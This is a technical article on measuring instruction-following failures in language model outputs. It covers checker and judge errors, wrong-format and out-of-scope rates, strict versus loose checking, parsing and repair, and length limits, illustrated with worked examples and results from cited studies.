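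Changing the judge affects the pass rate more than changing the seed does. When Xu and colleagues gave identical answers to three judges, a model's pass rate differed by 5 to 9 points between the strictest and the most lenient. The ranking of the 14 models hardly changed, so any of the three judges is good enough for choosing between models. But the difference matters when people read a violation rate as an absolute figure, as they usually do, for instance to estimate how many answers their software will reject.

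### How checker errors change a rate

Programs make mistakes too, often in the opposite direction from LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies, mostly on mathematics and code. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mainly erred by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, while LLM judges tended to err by accepting wrong ones. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi stress that the direction of error depends on what the checker tests and who wrote it. If the pattern carries over to output constraints, programs will tend to overstate violation rates and judges to understate them.

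The effect on a rate is easy to calculate. If v is the true violation rate, m the share of violations that the checker misses, and f the share of compliant outputs that it wrongly rejects, then

measured rate = v × (1 − m) + (1 − v) × f

If 5% of outputs violate the constraint (v), and the checker misses 10% of violations (m) and wrongly rejects 4% of compliant outputs (f), the measured violation rate is 8.3%, and nearly half of the reported violations are the checker's mistakes. When violations are rare, wrongful rejections distort the rate much more than missed violations do.

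Over-strict code is a common cause. One bullet-list checker that Xu and colleagues decided not to use fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single phrase in Markdown bold counts as a violation. (Loose checking would strip such markup before the test, while strict checking leaves the output as it is.)

A correct checker can also receive the wrong text. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked models to put their final answer between two tags so that only the text inside would be scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its responses. When the tags were missing, the checkers read the whole response, so a word count would include any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

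Anand and Chattaraj audited their checkers in two stages. After a pilot audit, they changed the checkers to ignore superficial differences, for example by accepting any list marker and removing the code-block markers that models often put around JSON. These changes flipped 8.0% of all verdicts, which could move a violation rate by up to eight percentage points if most of the flips went the same way.

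People then labelled about 500 outputs without seeing the checkers' verdicts. Their labels exposed a bug in the checker that limits titles to ten words: when an answer began with a code-block marker, the checker treated that line as the title and passed it. After the bug was fixed, 18 of the 19 audited checkers matched the human labels every time. The other checker, which requires at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 answers, which overstated the violation rate in that sample by 20 percentage points.

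This is a good result, but each checker had only 15 to 31 labels. A checker that is wrong 18% of the time would get 15 out of 15 right in about one in twenty audits. Three more checkers had only a spot check, and Anand and Chattaraj say a full audit with 100 labels per instruction is still needed. Even if a checker matched all 100 labels, an error rate of about 3% would remain plausible.

### Auditing a checker

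These experiences suggest a procedure that an evaluator can complete in a day or two for a handful of rules.

1. Run the checker on the reference answers, which should all pass. A failure means that the checker, the reference or the recorded rule is wrong. Repeat this whenever the code changes: after Xu and colleagues updated their checkers, the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed.

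2. Take outputs that pass and break one rule in each, for example by deleting a brace or adding a fourth word to a title. Also try valid outputs in an unusual form, such as a list without spaces. *Veritas* (2026) used this kind of test on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and found that the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.

3. Ask people to label real outputs without showing them the verdicts, and sample passes and failures separately so that rare violations are not missed. For one of its audits, *MultiVerse* took ten of each from every category of instruction. The evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose a checker passes 900 outputs and fails 100, and people label 50 from each group. If 2 of the 50 passes are really violations and 10 of the 50 failures are really compliant, the corrected count is 900 × 2/50 + 100 × 40/50 = 116,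 which is a rate of 11.6% instead of 10%.

4. Read every disagreement before blaming the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in a set of software tests, 24 of which rejected correct work. Its authors had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

5. If the checker is an LLM judge, count the verdicts that the program can't read. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because its responses hit a length limit before the verdict at the end. Record the judge's version, prompt and settings as well, since a later run with a different judge won't be comparable.

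6. Fix the checker, rescore the saved outputs and label a fresh sample, because the old labels have already guided the repair. Publish the number of labels and the errors in each direction next to the rate.

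## Measuring wrong format

Written as a formula, the wrong-format rate (WFR) of He and colleagues is:

WFR = outputs that break a stated format rule ÷ outputs whose instruction states a format rule

An output that breaks two format rules counts once. Length limits count as format rules, although they need checks of their own.

An evaluator also has to choose how to combine tasks of different sizes. Suppose a model gets the format wrong in 10 of 100 outputs on one task and in 250 of 500 on another. Pooling the outputs gives a WFR of 43%, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 30%. The pooled figure is better for estimating how many outputs software will reject, if the test set has the same mix of tasks as the real workload. The average is better for comparing models, because one large task can't dominate it.

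### Three checkers

Each checker below takes an output and returns a pass or a fail. "Trim" removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of a text.

```
comma_list(output):
    text = trim(output)
    if text is empty or contains a line break: FAIL
    for each item in split(text, ","):
        if trim(item) is empty: FAIL
    PASS

flat_list(output):
    value = parse output as JSON or, failing that, as a Python literal
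    if neither works, or value is not a list: FAIL
    if any item of value is a list or an object: FAIL
    PASS

json_keys(output, wanted):
    value = parse output as JSON
    if that fails, or value is not an object: FAIL
    if the set of keys in value differs from wanted: FAIL
    PASS
```

The second checker distinguishes the two outputs that ROUGE could not. It rejects {[1, 2, 3]} because of the braces and accepts [1, 2, 3], since the unwanted 3 is an error for the quality metric to measure. But all three checkers accept some outputs in the wrong format and reject some in the correct format.

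| Checker | Passes wrongly | Fails wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| comma_list | `battery; hinge; cable` | a list that continues on a second line after a comma |
| flat_list | `["battery, hinge, cable"]` | `[battery, hinge, cable]` |
| json_keys | `{"label": "positive", "label": "negative", "reason": "battery"}` | an object with the keys "label", "reason" and "confidence" |

The first checker accepts the semicolons because it treats the whole line as a single item. Requiring at least two items would catch them, but "The battery died, and the hinge broke" would still pass as a list of two. In the second row, the accepted output is a list containing one long string. The rejected one has no quotation marks, so a parser can't load it, though most people would call it a one-dimensional list. Rejecting it is correct only if the instruction asked for a list that a program can load.

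The repeated "label" key passes because Python's JSON parser silently keeps the last value. The third checker also ignores key order, so if an instruction fixes the order, the checker must compare lists instead of sets.

The extra "confidence" key is a subtler problem. The online shop asked for a JSON object that "has the keys" label and reason, but didn't forbid others. A checker that requires exactly two keys is enforcing a rule that isn't in the instruction. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, had the same kind of error. Its bullet-list checker required a minimum number of items that the prompt didn't specify, which accounted for five of the eight wrong verdicts in a hand audit of 100.

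### Strict and loose checking

Many format violations are correct answers with extra text or markup around them. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou, Lu and colleagues, has 541 English prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. To account for these additions, it reports both a strict and a loose score. Strict checking tests the output exactly as the model wrote it. Loose checking also tests copies without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold and italics, and accepts the output if any version passes. An output that opens with "Sure, here it is" or closes with "Hope this helps" can therefore pass the loose check.

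Bonás and colleagues use almost the same procedure. For their loose score, they check the original response, versions without the first or last line, and versions without Markdown formatting.

To see how the two methods differ, suppose the shop's model returns these four lines:

1. Here is the classification you asked for:
2. three backticks and the word "json", which open a Markdown code block
3. `{"label": "negative", "reason": "battery died after two days"}`
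4. three backticks, which close the block

The third line is exactly what the shop wanted.

| Version tested | Parses as JSON? |
|---|---|
| As written (strict) | no |
| Without the first line | no |
| Without the first and last lines | no |
| Without asterisks | no |
| Without the backtick lines | no |
| Without the backtick lines and the opening sentence | yes |

The output fails strict checking. It passes loose checking only if the evaluator removes both the code-block markers and the first line from the same version. A loose check that removes only asterisks and one line at each end would still reject it. Two evaluators who both report a "loose" WFR could therefore disagree on whether to accept one of the most common wrappers around JSON.

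The choice of method can also change which model looks better. Bonás and colleagues gave 18 models 200 single-turn prompts about Brazilian novels and counted a prompt as a success only if the response obeyed every constraint. Some of these constraints concern wording rather than format, so the failure rate is not a pure WFR.

| Model | Strict success | Loose success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.5% | 98.5% |
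| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Haiku comes last of the 18 under strict checking and joint twelfth under loose checking. Sonnet moves from just behind Sabiazinho-4 to well ahead of it. (Sabiazinho-4 is a Portuguese-language model from Maritaca AI, where most of the paper's authors work.) Haiku often failed because it put a Markdown heading above its text. On 13 prompts that required a particular first word, its response began with the heading's "#" instead.

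Loose checking can pass an output that doesn't follow all the rules in an instruction, because Bonás and colleagues test each rule against all the versions separately. In one example, the prompt asked for exactly eight lines whose first letters formed "CÉU" (Portuguese for "sky"). Haiku wrote a heading and seven more lines. With the heading, the output has eight lines but starts with "#". Without it, the first three lines begin with C, É and U, but only seven lines remain. A loose check could pass the line count on one version and the opening letters on the other, although no single version satisfies both rules. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring one version to pass every rule.

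Strict checking is right when a program reads the output, because a parser that expects a brace will stop at the word "Here". If the software already removes code blocks before parsing, the checker should do the same, ideally by calling the same function. Loose checking is better when a person reads the output, since few people would mind an opening sentence. Even then, the edits should cover only what readers ignore. For example, someone pasting a product description into a web page would have to delete "Sure, here it is" by hand every time.

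### How parsing and repair change the scores

Evaluation code has to extract the answer from a model's output before its content can be scored. Code that accepts almost any format hides format violations, while code that accepts very few counts correct answers as wrong and lowers the quality score.

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) used a lenient parser. UMBRELA is a prompt that asks a model to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a complete answer. The prompt tells the model to write only "##final score:" and the grade. The parser looked for that phrase, then for the letter O and a grade (the prompt also calls the final score O), and then for a number on its own. If it found none of these, it recorded a grade of 0.

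The smallest model, FLAN-T5-large, wrote only bare numbers. A strict checker would have given it a WFR of about 100%, but the parser classed at most 0.05% of its outputs as invalid. Llama 3 8B, whose format varied between outputs, had the highest invalid rate, at 1.6% to 1.9%. Accepting a bare "3" was reasonable, since the grade is clear, but it means the invalid rate measures how often the parser failed to extract a grade, not how often the model failed to follow the format.

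Recording failures as 0 creates another problem, because 0 is also a valid grade. In the 2020 test collection, 68% of the human grades are 0. If the same share holds for the passages with unreadable outputs, the default will match the human grade about two times in three, and the model will get credit for grades it never gave. In a collection of mostly relevant passages, the default would usually be wrong. Recording unreadable outputs with a separate value would avoid both errors.

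Farzi and Dietz say that format problems contributed significantly to the weaker models' lower scores. On the 2020 collection, agreement with human graders (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.115 for Llama 3 8B and 0.358 for DeepSeek V3. The defaults alone can't explain much of this gap, because fewer than 2% of Llama's outputs received the default. Outputs from which the parser took the wrong number might explain more, but the invalid rate doesn't count them.

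A strict parser can distort scores far more when one formatting error affects many answers. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Most tasks require a list of answers, which the scorer compares with the official list position by position. One missing line shifts all the later answers, so correct answers can be marked wrong. Sánchez and colleagues therefore wrote a light parser that fixed superficial faults, such as item labels left in the answers or a JSON list where the scorer required separate lines.

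| Model | Score before parsing | Score after parsing | Tasks with the expected line format, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 92.9%, 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 92.9%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 92.9%, 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 92.9%, 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 71.4%, 92.9% |

The score combines exact matches with character overlap. Before parsing, Kimi leads GLM by almost 15 points, and afterwards they are level. Parsing also moves Gemini ahead of GPT, which mattered because the two best frontier models went on to human grading. Members of the olympiad's jury gave Claude 79.5 points out of 100 and Gemini 60.5. These grades are closer to the parsed scores than to the raw ones, but the comparison is only suggestive because the jury also gave points for explanations.

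The last column shows that a format rate doesn't measure how much format affects quality. Claude, GPT and Kimi each had one task out of 14 in the wrong line format, and the parser repaired all three. Claude's score rose by 14 points, while the other two did not change. That one task can't explain Claude's whole gain, because its exact-match score rose by 15.3 points and a single task could add at most about eight. The parser must also have repaired answers that already had the expected line format, perhaps by removing labels, and a line-based format check would have missed those faults.

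Repair can lower a score. In Sánchez and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 31B drops from 23.3 to 23.2 after parsing, although they write that parsing never lowers a score. The loss is trivial here, but a more aggressive parser could change correct answers.

Repair can also make a very unreliable model look like a reliable one. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) asked models to extract details such as sample sizes and statistical methods from scientific articles and return them in JSON. When the models processed one article at a time, the share of broken outputs was 65.4% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, 41.5% for its 122-billion-parameter version, 3.1% for MiniMax-M2.5 and zero for Gemma 4 31B. Most broken outputs put the answer under the wrong key, such as "result" or "data" instead of "answers".

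Tan and colleagues repaired the outputs before scoring them, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. After repair, the small Qwen model scored 42.6 and MiniMax 42.7 on questions that asked for several linked details. These scores don't reflect that one model had broken the format about twenty times as often as the other. They are a fair measure of how well each model read the articles, but they don't help anyone whose software looks for "answers" and has no repair stage.

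The practical solution is to save the raw outputs, compute WFR on them, and then compute the quality score on the repaired outputs. The evaluator should publish both figures and the number of outputs repaired. If the repair uses a language model, it is also worth reading some of the repaired outputs, because the model could correct the answer while fixing the format.

### Familiar and unfamiliar formats

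Even capable models often break strict format rules, and how often depends heavily on which formats the test includes. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,300 format items, with questions covering 21 format rules and coding problems covering three. Programs checked the results. GPT-4.1 did best, with 86.9% of its outputs in the right format (a WFR of 13.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.0%, and the lowest score was 39.9%.

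The rules included `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box around a formula and often marks the final answer in training data. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct used it correctly every time. When the instruction asked for square brackets instead, as in `\boxed[]`, their success rates fell to 53% and 73%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models memorise particular formats during training and don't learn to follow formatting instructions in general. The drop fits that explanation well, although it comes from two models and one pair of formats. Evaluators therefore can't infer much from a low WFR on JSON about how a model will handle a delimiter that a company has invented.

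The benchmark includes three models in versions with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version scored lower on these formats each time. The gap was one or two points for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, but nearly 26 for Qwen3. In CAPITU, by contrast, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's strict success from 91.5% to 98.5%. Many of CAPITU's constraints involve counting words or planning sentences, and working through a draft is more likely to help with those than with choosing a bracket.

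These models date from 2025, so the absolute figures probably understate what current models can do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested in summer 2026, produced the expected line format on 13 of the 14 olympiad tasks without any parsing. That is better, but one answer per line is a common format, and 14 tasks are too few to give a precise rate.

### Forced-schema decoding

Software can also prevent many format errors while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, each selected using the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary. In forced-schema decoding, the software blocks any token that can't lead to a valid document under the schema, and the model selects from the rest. After `{"label": "negative"`, for example, the shop's software would allow a comma but not a closing brace, because the "reason" key is still missing.

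WFR then measures the whole system, including the schema and the decoder, and no longer shows whether the model would have followed the instruction unaided. An evaluator comparing models should therefore measure it with free decoding as well. The forced rate can still be above zero, because an output that reaches its length limit before the final brace is invalid JSON. The schema may also leave out part of the instruction. JSON Schema, the usual language for these rules, can limit the number of characters in a text but not the number of words. The model can therefore still break the shop's ten-word limit unless someone writes that limit as a pattern and the decoder supports patterns.

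The errors Tan and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of what forcing would remove. Of the 255 broken outputs from the small Qwen model, 240 had the wrong key and 15 had the right key with an empty list. A schema that fixed the key would have prevented the 240 and, if nothing else changed, lowered the error rate from 65.4% to about 4%. However, when the same model received all the articles on a topic in one prompt, all 66 of its errors were empty lists under the right key, so the same schema would have left that error rate at 16.9%.

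Empty lists arguably don't belong in WFR unless the instruction asks for at least one entry. They are valid JSON, and the fault is that the model found nothing. A schema can require an entry, but then a model that finds nothing must invent one, which replaces a visible failure with a false answer in the correct format.

A structured format may also make the answers themselves worse. In the olympiad challenge's open competition for small models, ten teams submitted runs both with and without JSON-structured output. The runs with structured output scored 4.66 points lower on average, the largest loss from any technique that Sánchez and colleagues measured. This was not a controlled experiment, and some of the loss may have come from extracting the answers afterwards. It would still be sensible to score a sample of answers with and without the schema before adopting it.

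## Measuring out-of-scope answers

An answer can have the right format and still be one that the instruction didn't allow, such as the label "disappointed" in the online shop's task. The out-of-scope rate (OOS) measures how often this happens:

OOS = outputs that break a stated scope rule ÷ outputs whose instruction states a scope rule

Almost all the scope rules that He and colleagues recorded are of three kinds. They differ in where the permitted answers come from.

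| Rule | Permitted answers | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list | labels named in the instruction | "disappointed", when the labels are positive, negative and mixed |
| Copy from the text | words that occur in the input | "beef noodles", when the text mentions only "noodles" |
| Use given entity types | types named in the instruction | a type called "complaint", when the types are dish and shop |

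He and colleagues kept 40 English tasks out of training. Of these, 22 have a list of choices and three require copying from the text. Entity-type rules occur only in the Chinese tasks, always together with a copying rule. OOS on the English tasks therefore mostly measures whether a model keeps to the listed choices.

When an output contains several answers, one illegal answer puts the whole output out of scope. Suppose 100 outputs list five entities each, and 20 of the outputs include one invented entity. OOS is 20%, although only 4% of the entities are invented. The 20% figure is more useful if software rejects the whole output, and the 4% figure is more useful if it can drop the invented entity and keep the rest. An empty list of entities breaks neither the copying rule nor the type rule, so a model that extracts nothing gets a perfect OOS of 0%.

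### Matching an answer to the permitted ones

OOS depends heavily on how closely an answer must match a permitted one. Suppose the shop asks for the label alone and a model answers 100 reviews, of which 80 contain exactly "positive", "negative" or "mixed". The checker could accept some of the other 20 as well:

| Matching rule | Example of a newly accepted answer | OOS |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | none | 20% |
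| Ignore capitals and final punctuation | "Negative." | 14% |
| Also accept a sentence containing one label | "This review is negative." | 9% |
| Also accept listed synonyms | "unfavourable" | 4% |

The outputs are the same in every row. A reader who sees only "OOS: 4%" can't tell whether the shop's software would accept 96% of the answers or 80%, so an evaluator should publish the matching rule with the rate.

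Real data show a similar effect. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) extracts option letters from 345,600 answers to multiple-choice questions. Its first two patterns, which look for a letter followed by punctuation, found an option in 94.1% of the answers. A third rule, which accepts a letter alone on the first line, found one in another 4.3%. The share with no readable option was 1.5%, but would have been almost four times as high without the third rule.

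Searching for a label inside a sentence is riskier than ignoring a full stop. The only label in "I wouldn't call this negative" is the wrong one. One label can also contain another, as in one task whose permitted answers are "plausible" and "not plausible". A search for "plausible" will match both, so the program should look for the longer label first. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reduces such errors by accepting a match only if exactly one option fits. It marks "both A and C" as incorrect and any other unmatched answer as invalid. It still describes extraction errors as common.

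An extraction rule can also fail to separate scope violations from format violations. The strict scorer in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, reads a letter from A to D inside an answer tag and gives zero if it can't find one. An "E" inside the tag (a scope violation) and a correct "B" without the tag (a format violation) therefore both get zero. A less strict version of the scorer accepts the bare "B".

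When a rule requires the answer to be copied from a particular text, the program has to search only that text. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) includes several failures on a task where the answer must be one of two objects mentioned in a question. The instruction gives "trophy" and "suitcase" as examples. One question was about a doctor who recommends more carbohydrates and exercise, and the right answer was "exercise". One version of the model answered "diet", which is wrong but appears in the question. Another answered "trophy", which it could only have taken from the instruction. A program that searched the whole prompt instead of the question would accept "trophy" as following the rule.

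The program also needs a rule for different forms of the same word. In another of these tasks, the text contained "one" and the model answered "1". A person might accept this answer, but software that highlights answers in the text could not find it.

### How OOS relates to accuracy

An out-of-scope answer to a classification question is always wrong, provided that the reference is one of the permitted labels. Accuracy therefore has two factors:

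accuracy = (1 − OOS) × accuracy among in-scope answers

Two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons. Suppose each labels 1,000 reviews for the shop.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and correct | 720 | 720 |
| Permitted but wrong | 240 | 80 |
| Not permitted | 40 | 200 |
| OOS | 4% | 20% |
| Accuracy among in-scope answers | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |

Model B breaks the rule five times as often, but it may be the better choice, because the shop's software can send a review with an illegal label to an employee instead of misfiling it. With model A, the software misfiles 240 reviews, compared with 80 for model B. B is cheaper if a misfiled review costs the shop more than a rejected one, but A is probably better if nobody is available to handle rejected reviews.

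The shop could also ask the model again, allowing only the three labels. When an answer is invalid, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* removes the model's final choice and blocks every token except the valid option letters. If model B got 60% of its 200 invalid answers right on the second attempt, its accuracy would rise to 84%, while the same success rate would raise model A's to only 74.4%. OOS is zero by design after this step, so the evaluator needs to record it beforehand.

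Ranking models only by their accuracy among in-scope answers is unfair, because a model may invent labels mostly for difficult reviews, which are then excluded. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, a study of multiple-choice tests, Hanna and Feng (2026) therefore report accuracy over all questions as well as over the answers their code could score. The two figures were nearly identical for most of their methods.

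The exceptions came from a method in which the model answers in its own words and a second step matches the answer to an option. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had seen the options, scored about 73% on MMLU when a language model did the matching and about 59% when a program did it by comparing strings and then meanings. Hanna and Feng found that the program left many answers unscored. Counting all of these as out of scope would have attributed the program's matching failures to the model.

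The formula also requires the accuracy scorer and the scope checker to use the same matching rule. If only the scorer ignores capitalization, "User" can be both correct and out of scope. If accuracy and OOS add up to more than 100%, that is a sure sign of this mistake.

### Merchant categories and lower-case labels

He and colleagues' item-classification case shows how OOS can help explain a change in accuracy. After the merchant training, illegal categories rose from 36.4% to 49.6% of answers, or 66 more in a test of 500 items, which is too many to be chance. The rise also lowered the highest possible accuracy from 63.6% to 50.4%. If the model had stayed equally accurate on its permitted answers, its total accuracy would have fallen by about a fifth, and the accuracy score alone could not have shown why.

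To test whether the similar wording of the two instructions explains the rise, an evaluator can check how many of the illegal answers appear in the merchant list. If most of the 66 additional ones do, the model is confusing the two tasks. If they appear in neither list, it has become worse at keeping to any list. The model already broke the rule in more than a third of its answers before the merchant training, so confusion with that task can't be the whole problem.

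When He and colleagues switched the labels "User" and "Agent" to lower case, they counted all four spellings, which makes it possible to compute OOS with and without regard to capitals:

| Model | OOS, exact case | OOS, ignoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on one task after another | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on all tasks together | 100% | 1% |
| Merged from several trained models | 76% | 14% |
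| DynaInst | 100% | 0% |
| He and colleagues' method | 29% | 7% |

A scorer that ignores case would rank DynaInst first, although DynaInst never followed the new instruction. The same scorer would rank the untrained model second from last, although only one model followed the instruction more often. The model trained on one task after another gave only irrelevant answers, so it failed whether or not the scorer ignored case.

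A measure called "exact match" doesn't necessarily prevent this. The code in Hugging Face's *exact match* converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. AllenNLP's *squad*, which documents functions from the official scoring script for a question-answering benchmark, describes the same steps. They make sense for short factual answers. But for multiple-choice letters, the Hugging Face code would delete the option "A" as an article, so an empty output would match "A" and count as correct.

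The model trained with He and colleagues' own method had an encouraging but modest result, complying in only one more answer per 100 than the untrained model. The better evidence for the method is that this model learned the capitalised labels and could still switch, while the other trained models mostly could not switch. Compliance is also weak evidence that the answers were right. Of the untrained model's 70 permitted answers, 69 were "agent", which suggests it barely distinguished the two speakers.

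### Label adherence and label coherence

In 2023, Kim and colleagues had already distinguished between answering with one of the allowed labels and choosing the correct one. They were testing a way to make models follow instructions better without further training. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens under the real instruction and again under a deliberately bad one, such as an instruction to give the opposite of what the user asks for. It then multiplies the second set of scores by a fraction, usually 0.3, and subtracts the result from the first set.

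They used 58 classification tasks to see what kinds of answers this changed. Label adherence is the share of answers that fall within the task's labels, whether or not they are correct, so it is essentially 1 − OOS. Label coherence is the share that match the right label in meaning, even if the wording is not permitted. If the right answer is "True" and the only other label is "False", the measures work as follows:

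| Output | Exact match | Label adherence | Label coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes |
| False | no | yes | no |
| Correct | no | no | yes |
| Perhaps | no | no | no |

Label coherence helps explain a high out-of-scope (OOS) rate. If many out-of-scope answers are synonyms of a valid label, such as "Correct", the model is doing the task but wording the label differently, and a clearer instruction or a table of synonyms may solve the problem. Answers like "Perhaps", which don't correspond to any label, need a different remedy.

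But Kim and colleagues decided which words mean the same thing by collecting synonyms from the outputs in their own experiments, ignoring capitals and some punctuation when matching. They count "Disagree" as "contradiction" and "Unknown" as "neutral", for example. A new model would get a lower score if it expressed the same judgement with a word they hadn't seen. Their adherence measure has a similar weakness because it takes the permitted labels from the reference answers. If no review in the shop's test set had "mixed" as its reference, this method would count "mixed" as out of scope even though the instruction allows it.

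A more accurate model can adhere less closely to the allowed labels. Exact match rose with model size across three versions of Tk-Instruct, a family of models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, but the 3-billion-parameter version had higher label adherence and label coherence than the 11-billion-parameter one. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions more strictly, which is hard to reconcile with the larger model's lower adherence. They also found that the 3-billion-parameter model, without their method, kept to the labels well but often gave the same one. A model that always answers "True" has an OOS of zero, so it helps to check how often each label appears.

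### When every answer is in scope and the request still fails

A model can choose a permitted label and ignore what the instruction asked it to do with the choice. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this by giving models unusual instructions for familiar tasks. They asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) is

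IFFR = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

where "correctly" always refers to the original answer. A high rate means that the model knew the answer and gave it even when told not to.

The tests covered five sizes of Qwen3.5 on nine datasets, with three wordings of each instruction. The table gives the average IFFR for one dataset of each kind.

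| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 95.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 89.8% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 29.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 2.7% | 17.7% |

OOS would be zero throughout the first two columns because, for these tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the model's scores for only the permitted labels and took the highest-scoring one as its answer. The smallest model could therefore fail in more than 95% of the cases within its knowledge while always answering with a permitted label.

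Restricting IFFR to questions the model can answer changes the result considerably. On the sentiment data, when asked for the opposite sentiment, the largest model gave the true one in 10.0% of its answers. Only about a quarter of these were failures to follow the instruction. In the rest, the model had misjudged the text under the normal instruction, so reversing its judgement produced the true label.

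A low IFFR can overstate how well a model follows instructions, especially in arithmetic. If the answer is 12 and the instruction asks for twice that, a model that returns 30 has failed, but IFFR counts only a response of 12 as a failure. The 2-billion-parameter model's 21.5% is also based on very few questions, since it solved about 11 of the 180 under the normal instruction. On four-option questions, random guessing would give an IFFR of only 25%. The fall from 95.7% to 4.2% is still convincing because the larger model also did better on the normal task, though it comes from a single family of models.

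### Staying within an assigned subject

Companies often use "scope" more broadly to mean the subjects an assistant may discuss. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) measured whether models kept to this kind of scope and followed other rules. They paired 600 customer questions from an internal test set at Yellow.ai, a company that builds business chatbots, with relevant passages and instructions for five kinds of support assistant. One instruction tells an IT assistant to refuse requests unrelated to IT, such as those about billing or cooking.

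An LLM judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, listed the rules that each response broke. Tripathi and colleagues define four types of violation: subject, format, tone and procedure. They tested 13 models or settings, including these:

| Model | Violations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 660 | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 731 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% |

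Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini had 47% more violations. This supports Tripathi and colleagues' view that an accurate model doesn't necessarily follow instructions. They say they chose Claude as the judge because its judgments agreed best with people's in a preliminary test. However, Claude was judging its own responses, so small differences between it and the other models deserve little weight.

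These totals are not comparable with OOS. They combine all four types, so they don't show how often a model strayed from its subject. They also count violations instead of responses. GPT-5's 660 violations average 1.1 per response, but they could be spread over most of the 600 responses or concentrated in a few. The judge looked for both stated and implicit rules and decided which were relevant to each question, so the number of rules it applied could vary.

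Some violations may have been unavoidable, because a model can't give two different sentences as its only reply. For a question outside its subject, the IT assistant's instruction requires the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that." The general prompt that followed it requires a different sentence, beginning "I am sorry I cannot answer your query."

An evaluator can measure this wider kind of scope as a rate by having people mark which questions are outside the assigned subject. If the instruction fixes the wording of the refusal, a program can then count how many of those questions got some other reply. It should also count refusals of questions inside the subject, because an assistant that refused everything would give no out-of-scope answers. Suppose a test has 500 questions inside the subject and 100 outside it. An assistant that answers 10 of the outside questions and refuses 50 of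 the inside ones has an error rate of 10% on each group. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on what the company loses by answering a cooking question and by turning away a customer with an IT problem.

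## Measuring wordiness and broken length limits

An output can be too long because it exceeds a limit the user stated, or because it contains more than the task needs. Suppose a customer asks when a shop opens, and the limit is 50 words. A 45-word answer that includes the shop's history is within the limit, but most of it is unnecessary. If the limit were three words, "Nine on weekdays, ten on Sundays" would exceed it, even though the customer needs all of that information.

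He and colleagues define the wordy rate (WR) as the share of outputs longer than a threshold, but they don't give the threshold, so nobody can reproduce their WR exactly. WFR also covers stated length limits, so one long answer can raise both rates. Suppose 12 of 100 story titles break their three-word limit, and WR uses the same threshold. Both rates are then 12% on that task, and averaging them would count each of the 12 mistakes twice.

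An evaluator can avoid this by applying only one length test to each output. If the instruction states a number, a violation counts in WFR and the output is left out of WR. Otherwise, including when the instruction only asks the model to be brief, the output is scored for WR. This method misses padding that stays under a generous limit, as in the 45-word answer about opening hours. Reporting length violations as a separate line within WFR also helps, because shortening a title is a different repair from adding a missing brace.

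### Choosing a threshold

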